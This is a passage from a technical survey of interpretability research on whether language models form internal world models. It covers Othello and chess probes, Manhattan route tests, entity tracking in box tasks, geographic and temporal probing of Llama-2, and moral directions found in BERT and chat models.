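Another approach tests whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other, without examining its neurons. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat a world as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with fixed rules for which moves each state allows and which state each move leads to. A model recovers this world if it gives more than negligible probability to every valid sequence of moves and to no invalid ones.

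Counting legal next moves is a poor test of whether a language model has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 variant in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the game, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

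The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, suggests a better test. In the smallest automaton for a given set of sequences, any two different states can be told apart by some continuation that is valid from one and not from the other. That continuation may be many moves long, so a test of single moves can miss it. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

- Compression takes two routes to the same state. In Othello, F4, D3, C6, D6, C5 and F4, D3, C5, D6, C6 produce the same board, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. The score is the share of such cases in which it does.
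- Distinction takes routes to two different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that really separate the states which the model also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues' main example was Manhattan. They turned taxi journeys into lists of directions such as "East, North" and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained some models on the shortest routes between two points and others on random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. They also tested the two original Othello models.

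| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To see what map the taxi models had learned, Vafa and colleagues generated thousands of routes and drew the streets those routes required. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not work without one. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain these streets, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map came out much closer to the real one.

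The faults made some models fail when some of their outputs were replaced. With no turns replaced, the shortest-route model gave valid directions for 99% of journeys. Replacing 1% of its turns with other legal turns cut this to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still gave valid directions for 97% of journeys when half its turns were replaced. The Othello models differed in the same way. With 10% of moves replaced, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally, while the random-game model completed 97%.

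Vafa's explanation, in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, is that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games expose a model to the full range of legal moves. This makes it risky to generalise from Othello-GPT to language, because people write for a purpose, and ordinary text is therefore probably more like championship games than random ones.

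A stricter standard is soundness, which requires a model's chosen move to be legal after every valid sequence. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tested 24 chess models against an opponent that always played legally but chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests, but the opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games. A model trained on human games from Lichess did better in familiar openings, but after 60 random opening moves it made an illegal move in 86.4% of games.

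Balogh and Jelasity also report that the board their probes read had little connection with the moves the models predicted. But they probed only the last layer, and Hazineh and colleagues' edits to an Othello model had almost no effect when made that late. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether a chess model uses its board in earlier layers, and it need not conflict with Karvonen's finding that editing a chess model changed its moves.

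### What carries over to a new task

Someone who understands a game can use the board for things other than choosing a move, such as counting discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a test called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. Although it is called a probe, the test uses the model's answers rather than its hidden states. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled move sequences, and record its answers on new ones, then repeat the process with fresh labels. A model that generalises by board should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board.

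Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned model's answer. The two scores, for respecting state and distinguishing state, are

R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where P is the probability over random labellings and pairs of sequences. Suppose P1 and P2 are two routes to board P, and Q is a route to a different board. Four rounds of fine-tuning might go as follows.

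| Label of board P | Label of board Q | Answer for P1 | Answer for P2 | Answer for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model makes one mistake, on P2 in the third round. P1 and P2 get the same answer in three rounds out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with Q gives five matches out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Without the mistake, R-IB would be 1, and D-IB would be 0.5 because two random labels agree half the time. A model that gave the same answer to everything would also get an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

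They adapted this test to numerical answers and ran it on a transformer trained to predict the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

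They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They then had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple predictor was given the true states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

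The failure may have more to do with that transformer's design than with learning from prediction. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours, and its representation of position stayed too rough for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training, and their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. However, this limit gave the transformer part of the answer, because in Newton's physics the next position does not depend on the distant past.

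On Othello, the transformer scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. The same network without training on Othello moves scored 0.708 and 0.843, so that training had not made it generalise more by board. This seems to be partly because the trained network tended to group boards by their legal next moves. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.625 when their legal moves differed and only 0.458 when they were the same. This makes sense for a model trained only to predict moves, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction.

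The grouping is only a tendency, though, and the model can still use the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the network that had not been trained on moves. The low scores also come from tests that used ten-move openings and about 100 labelled examples at a time. They are good evidence that the model doesn't sort games by board position by default, but weak evidence that it doesn't represent the board at all.

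### What counts as a world model?

These tests disagree partly because they define a world model differently. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 definition concerns only behaviour. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Kenneth Li, who led the original Othello-GPT study, and his colleagues Viégas and Wattenberg look instead for a simplified picture of the world inside the network. They reject a purely behavioural definition because a program could play perfect noughts and crosses by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and they argue that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game.

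In Othello, the world is the game in progress and the data are the list of moves. The simplified picture is a board with each square marked mine, yours or empty. The hidden states contain a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, recovers this picture from them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to rule out trivial cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function recovers the picture from the data directly.
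- It is emergent if no equally simple function recovers it from the output.
- It is causal if changing the picture changes some aspect of the output in the way one would predict, and causally complete if the picture alone determines the whole output.

They do not require the network to simulate what a move would do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines the target more broadly, to include the rules for updating the board and for legal moves as well as the board itself. It still concludes that a system like Othello-GPT can learn an internal model of the board and these rules.

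| Requirement | Othello-GPT trained on random games |
|---|---|
| A simple probe recovers the board | Met |
| Learned | Probably met, since the probes beat any prediction that ignores flips |
| Emergent | Met, since different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | Met by the editing experiments |
| Causally complete | Not shown, and unlikely given its shortcuts |
| Same continuations after two routes to a position | Nearly met, at 0.98 |
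| Sound | Not met |
| Generalises by board on new tasks | Met weakly at best, judging by a similar model |

The model is not perfectly sound, and it errs more often just after a player has passed. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of these. Transcripts don't record passes, so the model has to infer them from the board, which a person replaying the game could do without trouble.

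None of these definitions requires the network to compute the board with a single compact procedure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for a network that combines a world model with brittle heuristics, so that the world model explains only part of its behaviour. Critics who call Othello-GPT a bag of heuristics and defenders who say it has a world model can therefore both be right.

### Can local rules add up to a model?

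Othello-GPT's architecture may have left few alternatives to local rules. Flips depend on earlier flips, so replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in order, and the model has only eight layers. It also can't build on the finished board from the previous move. As one commenter on Lin and colleagues' post explains, by the layer where that board is available, the model has already computed the current one. It therefore has to check many parts of the board at once.

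Another commenter compares this to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers. Each component performs only a trivial logical operation, but the circuit as a whole carries out an algorithm for addition. On this view, what matters is whether a short description could generate the full list of rules. The game's one rule about trapping enemy discs in a line does this for legal moves, since it generates all 1,036 patterns. The rule about A4 is harder to defend this way, because a proper algorithm would not make a guess that later layers have to correct. Nobody has yet listed all of Othello-GPT's rules, so we don't know how far the comparison holds.

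A forum post called *The Heuristics Hypothesis* goes further, proposing that networks in general handle new situations by combining local rules in new ways. This would explain why Othello-GPT could handle boards that no game can reach. Such a board is still made of ordinary rows and diagonals, and a rule about three squares works the same way whatever is on the other 61.

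## Do models trained on ordinary text represent the world it describes?

Researchers can compute the exact board position from an Othello transcript, but they can rarely do the same for the situation ordinary prose describes. Computer programs fall between the two. People write them as text, but every command has a defined effect, so a researcher can run a program and record its state after each step.

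### Programs that move a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples listed five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a random program of six to ten commands that turned each starting grid into its final one. The text never showed a grid partway through a program. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

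Jin and Rinard then probed the model's hidden states as it wrote. After each command, they used probes to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% on all three combined, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and a probe with two scored 82.3%.

The probes could have gotten these scores even if the hidden states contained only a list of the commands so far. The probes trained on the correct positions, so they might have learned to carry out the commands themselves. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In another, which they call adversarial, "turn right" meant move forward, "move" meant turn left, and the other commands also got new meanings. They ran the programs again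 under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions. For a robot that starts facing north and receives the commands "turn right" and "move", the three sets of meanings give different results.

| Meanings | Where the robot ends up | Linear probe | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One square east, facing east | 63.2% | 79.1% |
| Left and right swapped | One square west, facing west | 57.3% | 76.7% |
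| Adversarial | One square north, facing west | 53.1% | 66.7% |

If the hidden states contained only the list of commands, a probe should learn any of these meanings about equally well. If they encode the robot's real position, the new probes have to convert that position into a different one and should do worse, which they did. The adversarial comparison overstates the case because its meanings make all five commands turn or move the robot, whereas the two marker commands originally did neither, so the new positions are harder to work out from any source. Swapping left and right leaves the difficulty about the same, and the drop is then smaller, at 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the most flexible one. But a small drop is expected if the model encodes the real path, because the new path is usually its mirror image. The gap also grew in the second half of training, as the model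 got better at writing correct programs. So the model encodes something about the robot's situation, although the flexible probes probably computed some of it themselves.

Bender and Koller expected that a learner would have to be specially equipped to benefit from examples of inputs and outputs, but Jin and Rinard's model learned to use them just by predicting tokens. Still, few texts set out the state of the world before and after each event as neatly as its training data did.

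### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the base models, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They used the same method to predict the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, as well as locations at smaller scales and more recent dates.

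They scored the probes by R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

On the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the linear probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death. They reached only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have learned linear representations of space and time and have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

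They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model only encodes which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could assign each direction its country's average latitude and predict that latitude for every town there. The geography would then come from the coordinates the researchers had supplied to the probe. For example, if two towns are at latitudes 10 and 12 in one country and two are at 50 and 52 in another, the probe predicts 11, 11, 51 and 51. Its squared errors add up to 4, compared with 1,604 for guessing the overall average of 31, so its R² is 0.998, even though its predictions don't show which town in either country is further north.

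To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error on places in the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put the country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model encodes location itself.

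They also intervened on single neurons in the smallest model. Holding one time-related neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off one space-related neuron made the model worse at predicting some words, such as "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These tests cover only a few chosen neurons, but unlike the probes, they provide evidence about whether the model uses the information.

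### How far word averages get

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing of places and historical figures without a language model. He represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings, the fixed vectors that older systems used. Probes on these averages still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the places' coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the figures' years of death.

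Word vectors contain this much geographic information because people write differently about different regions. Barenholtz found that the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west are closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Each of these words is a rough, indirect clue to a place's longitude.

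Averaging the vectors of the words in a name is a poor way to represent a particular place. The words in "St. Peter's Basilica" appear in the names of churches all over the world. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

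| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error on places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

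On all the released places, Barenholtz's probes on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.87, close to the published result. The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and nearly match Llama-2 on year of death. The language models compare better on median error than on R². Pythia's median error is about half that of the article vectors, but R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent lowers the score a lot.

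Most of Llama-2's lead over the word averages comes from finding the right country or century. Guessing the average position of each place's true country scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, higher than any of the models. Guessing from the century alone scores 1.00 (to two decimal places) on year of death. Barenholtz also measured how well each method orders places within a country, using a correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within a century, no method usefully ordered people by year of death.

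Another of his results is more favorable to the idea of a map. He removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe's overall R² was near zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore encodes more of the layout within countries than an ordinary probe shows, and most of this information is not available from averaged word vectors. It might come from richer word associations, such as the names of provinces and rivers, or from something closer to a map.

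Barenholtz then left whole continents out of the probe's training data. Every method did worse than guessing the average of the missing coordinates, and Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2's median error in longitude was over 150 degrees. This is a harsh test, because without the Americas the probe is trained on very few places far to the west and has to extrapolate. Failure is therefore weaker evidence against a map than success would have been for one. Llama-2 did slightly better with missing historical periods, with an R² of 0.19, while the static vectors all scored below zero.

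Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison between article vectors and language models is uneven. For the article vectors, someone has already matched each name to the right page, while Llama-2 has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. The vectors and the set of places also both come from Wikipedia. He offers the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can support this level of decoding, not as an explanation of what Llama-2 does. His largest model has 7 billion parameters, and his method has no bearing on interventions such as Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron experiments or the edits to Othello-GPT. He reports similar results for probes of pain and emotion, which a later section covers.

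His findings weaken the argument from probing, but they don't show that the models lack a map. Bender and Koller accept that networks learn which words are similar, and that similarity contains a good deal of geography, so an accurate geographical probe is roughly what both sides should expect.

### Keeping track of a story

Static vectors can't track changes in a story, because "apple" has the same vector before and after somebody eats the apple. To follow the story, a model has to combine the words in order. In an early study of this, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, on instructions for pouring, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid, and on transcripts of a text adventure game. They then used linear probes to try to recover the final state of each beaker or object.

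The probe on T5 was right about 75.5% of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker had changed was right for 62.7%. The probe was right about every beaker at once in 14.3% of cases, and the assumption in none. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), later work by Kim and Schuster found that trivial cases accounted for most of the reported accuracy.

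An intervention in the 2021 study has held up better. Li and colleagues prepared two texts about the same set of beakers, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They took T5's hidden states for the first text and replaced the part describing the second beaker with the matching part from the second text. This mixture came from no actual text, and both beakers should be empty in it. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. BART's results were lower but showed the same pattern.

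BART and T5 process a whole passage before they write anything, so the hidden states at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later. Most current models process text from left to right, so a later sentence can't change the hidden states of an earlier one. If such a model tracks the situation as it changes, it has to store the updates in the hidden states of later text.

Researchers now usually study this with Kim and Schuster's boxes task. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the model gets a list of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to twelve changes, and has to state the final contents. If a box never changes, the model can answer correctly by copying from the opening list, so those cases have to be scored separately.

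Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used this task to find out when a model works out what a box contains. In one of their examples, a peach starts in Box 1, someone adds a watch, and someone else moves an apple there from Box 0. The text ends "Box 1 contains the". At that point, the model's hidden states should show where every object is if it has been tracking all seven boxes, but only what is in Box 1 if it works out the answer at the end.

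In CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with extra training on code, probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. The box's earlier contents were no easier to decode in earlier layers, so the model doesn't seem to work through the changes one at a time across its layers. Instead, it gathers the relevant items from the whole text in parallel.

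Tang and colleagues also found that when an object is removed from a box, the model tags it as something not to mention. The tag applies to the object in general, rather than to its place in that box. They used this finding to predict errors that existing tests had missed, then confirmed that models make them. A person keeping a mental picture of the boxes would have no reason to make these mistakes.

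*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reaches the same answer through a quite different experiment. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model reads an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, then has to answer what is in R. Earlier research suggests that a model labels each box and its object with a shared tag, such as 0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock, and 2 for T and the toy. The model could update the whole scene, attaching the sock to R straight after the swap. Or it could keep the original pairs and remember only that 0 and 1 have changed places. When asked about R, it would then change R's 0 to a 1 and retrieve the object tagged 1.

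Oh and Demberg used activation patching to trace how information moved through Gemma2-9B, a Google model. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Information about the boxes had its effect mainly after the swap and most strongly at the point of answering. 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

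One group of these heads acts as a pointer, passing on the answer's position in the text rather than the answer itself. When Oh and Demberg replaced the heads' attention pattern with one from a prompt whose answer was in the first position, the model's score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When they took the pattern from a prompt with different objects but the same answer position, the score for that prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26.

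Both mechanisms differ from how Othello-GPT works, since its hidden states encode most of the board at every move. Tang and colleagues also contrast their results with small models that were trained specifically on tracking tasks and combine changes step by step across their layers. They suspect that the difference comes from the text. The boxes task names each object, so the model can always go back and find the answer, but an Othello transcript never mentions the colour of a disc.

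Drożdż and Heilbron interpret their results more generously, as evidence that models track a situation much as readers do. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and compared models with 48 people on where an object ended up. Participants answered 75.3% of open questions and 79.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and did worse when there were more objects and moves. Models reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no errors at any level of difficulty. Models still did well when the objects had made-up names, so they weren't just guessing the usual place for a familiar object.

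That is good evidence of ability, but the experiment tested only the models' answers. It can't show whether they updated a picture of the scene as they read or searched the story when asked, because a model could score perfectly either way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that a simple probe be able to recover the picture. CodeLlama fails that test for all seven boxes together but does fairly well for the one box in question.

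Research on stories more generally also provides some evidence. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) looked for model components tied to characters' agency, the order of events and the building of a coherent world. Switching off the components for agency and event order had some effects specific to those aspects, but switching off the components for world building did not.

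### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A model can also encode a situation correctly and still fail to act on it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a grid and took a long random walk across it. The model saw only the list of words along the walk. After enough steps, the hidden states for neighbouring words moved closer together, and the overall arrangement of the hidden states came to resemble the grid.

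The tested models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, could usually continue the walk with a neighbouring word if they did so immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so the models had the information but had trouble using it in the separate reply.

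In a second, harder task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were around 40%, on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' hidden states reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Leading reasoning models, which write out their steps, did better but were still unreliable.

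Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, examined cases where a model gets a simple question wrong. Their prompts paired names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked which task went with one of the names. When gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered incorrectly, a probe on its hidden states still found the right task 73% of the time.

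When a probe on a model's hidden states finds the right answer to a question the model gets wrong, the information may also be present in the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a question that has two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model will always choose A, even though B's score shows which answer is correct. A probe on the hidden states could then be right about every one of the model's errors without using any information missing from the scores. When Ravulapalli and Chadha compared hidden states with output scores in a fully trained Pythia model, they found no detectable advantage for the hidden states.

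Steering the model, by pushing its hidden state towards whichever answer the probe had decoded, corrected 3 of 324 errors early in the training of Pythia-1.4B. By the end of training it corrected 174 of 271, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The information the probe decodes is therefore close to a form that the later layers can use, although the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction of the push.

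Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, got a much more negative result from the same family of models. In six sizes of Pythia, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by training step 1,000 of about 143,000. Yet for 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random one. The two studies used different tasks and edits of very different sizes. Xun's standard edit adds a vector of length 1, while Ravulapalli and Chadha's is half as long as the hidden state. Xun also tried other strengths and found little change, so the size of the edit may not explain the whole difference.

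A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for matching the probe mainly disturbed the probe's readings and changed 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features.

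## Do language models have internal directions for right and wrong?

Researchers can check a model's representation of an Othello board against the true board, and its representation of a town's latitude against an atlas, but they have no instrument for measuring whether an act is wrong. When they look for moral structure inside a model, they therefore compare it with what people say. A direction that passes their tests tracks moral opinion, or the way people write about it.

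### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues were the first to report such a direction in a transformer. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words in books and English Wikipedia. They picked 54 verbs, from "murder" through "dream" to "compliment", and put each into ten questions, such as "Should I lie?" and "Is it okay to lie?" For each verb, they averaged BERT's representations of the ten questions into one list of numbers.

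They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with "kill" at (−3,1), "lie" at (−1,−1), "help" at (1,−1) and "love" at (3,1). The squares of the first numbers sum to 20 and those of the second numbers to 4, so the first principal component runs along the axis of the first number and explains 20/24, or 83%, of the variance. This direction also happens to order the verbs from bad to good, although the method uses no information about which verbs are good or bad.

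In BERT, the first principal component explained 25.64% of the variance and ran from "kill" and "murder" to "congratulate" and "smile". Random sets of verbs gave a first component that explained 14.73% on average and had at best a moderate correlation with human ratings. So the moral direction is the main difference among verbs chosen to differ morally, but not among BERT's verbs in general.

Schramowski and colleagues scored other phrases by their position along this direction and compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 participants in Darmstadt and 0.79 for 234 people online. In the table, 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no.

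| Phrase | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The score for "killing time" shows that the direction responds to more than the verb. But BERT's score for eating meat is almost the same as its score for eating humans, and its score for helping old people is barely above neutral. The survey also included many strongly good and strongly bad acts, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

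On a harder test, the direction picked the more acceptable of two similar sentences in 84% of 966 pairs. In one pair, the narrator shoots at a paper target in one sentence and at a person in the other. Using the score to filter out words that pushed a sentence towards the bad end also made another model, GPT-2, less toxic. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. The score is therefore useful, but these results don't show that BERT itself uses the direction, because nobody changed BERT's own activity. Schramowski and colleagues say they do not aim to show that such models "understand" morality.

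The direction may have come from extra training on pairs of sentences. Schramowski and colleagues had used SBERT, a version of BERT with such training, to combine the hidden states for separate tokens into one list of numbers per question. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) simply averaged the hidden states instead. For an English BERT, the correlation with the human ratings was −0.13. After they trained models on sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages tested: English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese.

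Those labels record people's judgements about what sentences mean, so the English result isn't clean evidence of what a model can learn from form alone. It also doesn't show that the untuned model lacked the information. Averaging tokens is a crude way to represent a sentence, and the averages may have varied most along something other than morality. If so, a labelled probe could still have found a moral direction. A Chinese BERT reached 0.70 with plain averages.

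Hämmerl and colleagues studied whether multilingual models pick up the moral norms of different cultures. The models' moral scores varied between languages, but when the researchers compared the models with people from several countries on a moral questionnaire, the differences did not necessarily match the human ones. They also found that the models relied heavily on individual words and had trouble with negation, which is a serious weakness in a moral score because "you should kill" and "you should not kill" share nearly all their words.

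### Reading and changing a chat model

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) moved from BERT to chat models in *Representation Engineering*. They prompted the model to consider how much of a concept each short description of right or wrong behaviour contained, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They paired the states at random, subtracted one state in each pair from the other, and took the first principal component of the differences as the direction. They needed labels only to decide which end of it represented right and which represented wrong. The direction was 85.0% accurate.

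The result depends partly on the prompt. In a parallel experiment on which of two situations people would prefer, accuracy dropped sharply when Zou and colleagues presented the situations without the question. The direction may therefore reflect an answer the model is about to output, rather than something it computes whenever a text describes a wrong act.

Zou and colleagues also used an immorality direction to monitor a model as it wrote. The score rose when the text turned to threatening children with a firearm, but it also rose at the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour. The probes in the first section failed in the same way when they flagged questions about how to "kill" a Python process.

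To test for an effect on behaviour, they trained small additions to two Llama 2 chat models that shifted the models' hidden states towards or away from immorality and power-seeking. The models then played 30 text adventure games that score the immorality of a player's choices.

| Model | Towards immorality | Unchanged | Away from immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 110.0 | 100.2 | 93.5 |
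| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 97.6 | 96.6 | 92.4 |

The scores move in the expected order, though only slightly for the larger model. The models shifted away from immorality earned about as many points in the games as before. But the shifts came from different prompts than the 85.0% result did, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction behind that result affects behaviour.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction affects what the model writes. Among five ways of finding a direction for preferred situations, logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, gave the most accurate one, but pushing along it hardly changed the model's output. The difference of means, a simpler method, did best across all the tests. Later researchers have often used it to find moral directions, including in the largest study so far.

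### Five kinds of moral concern

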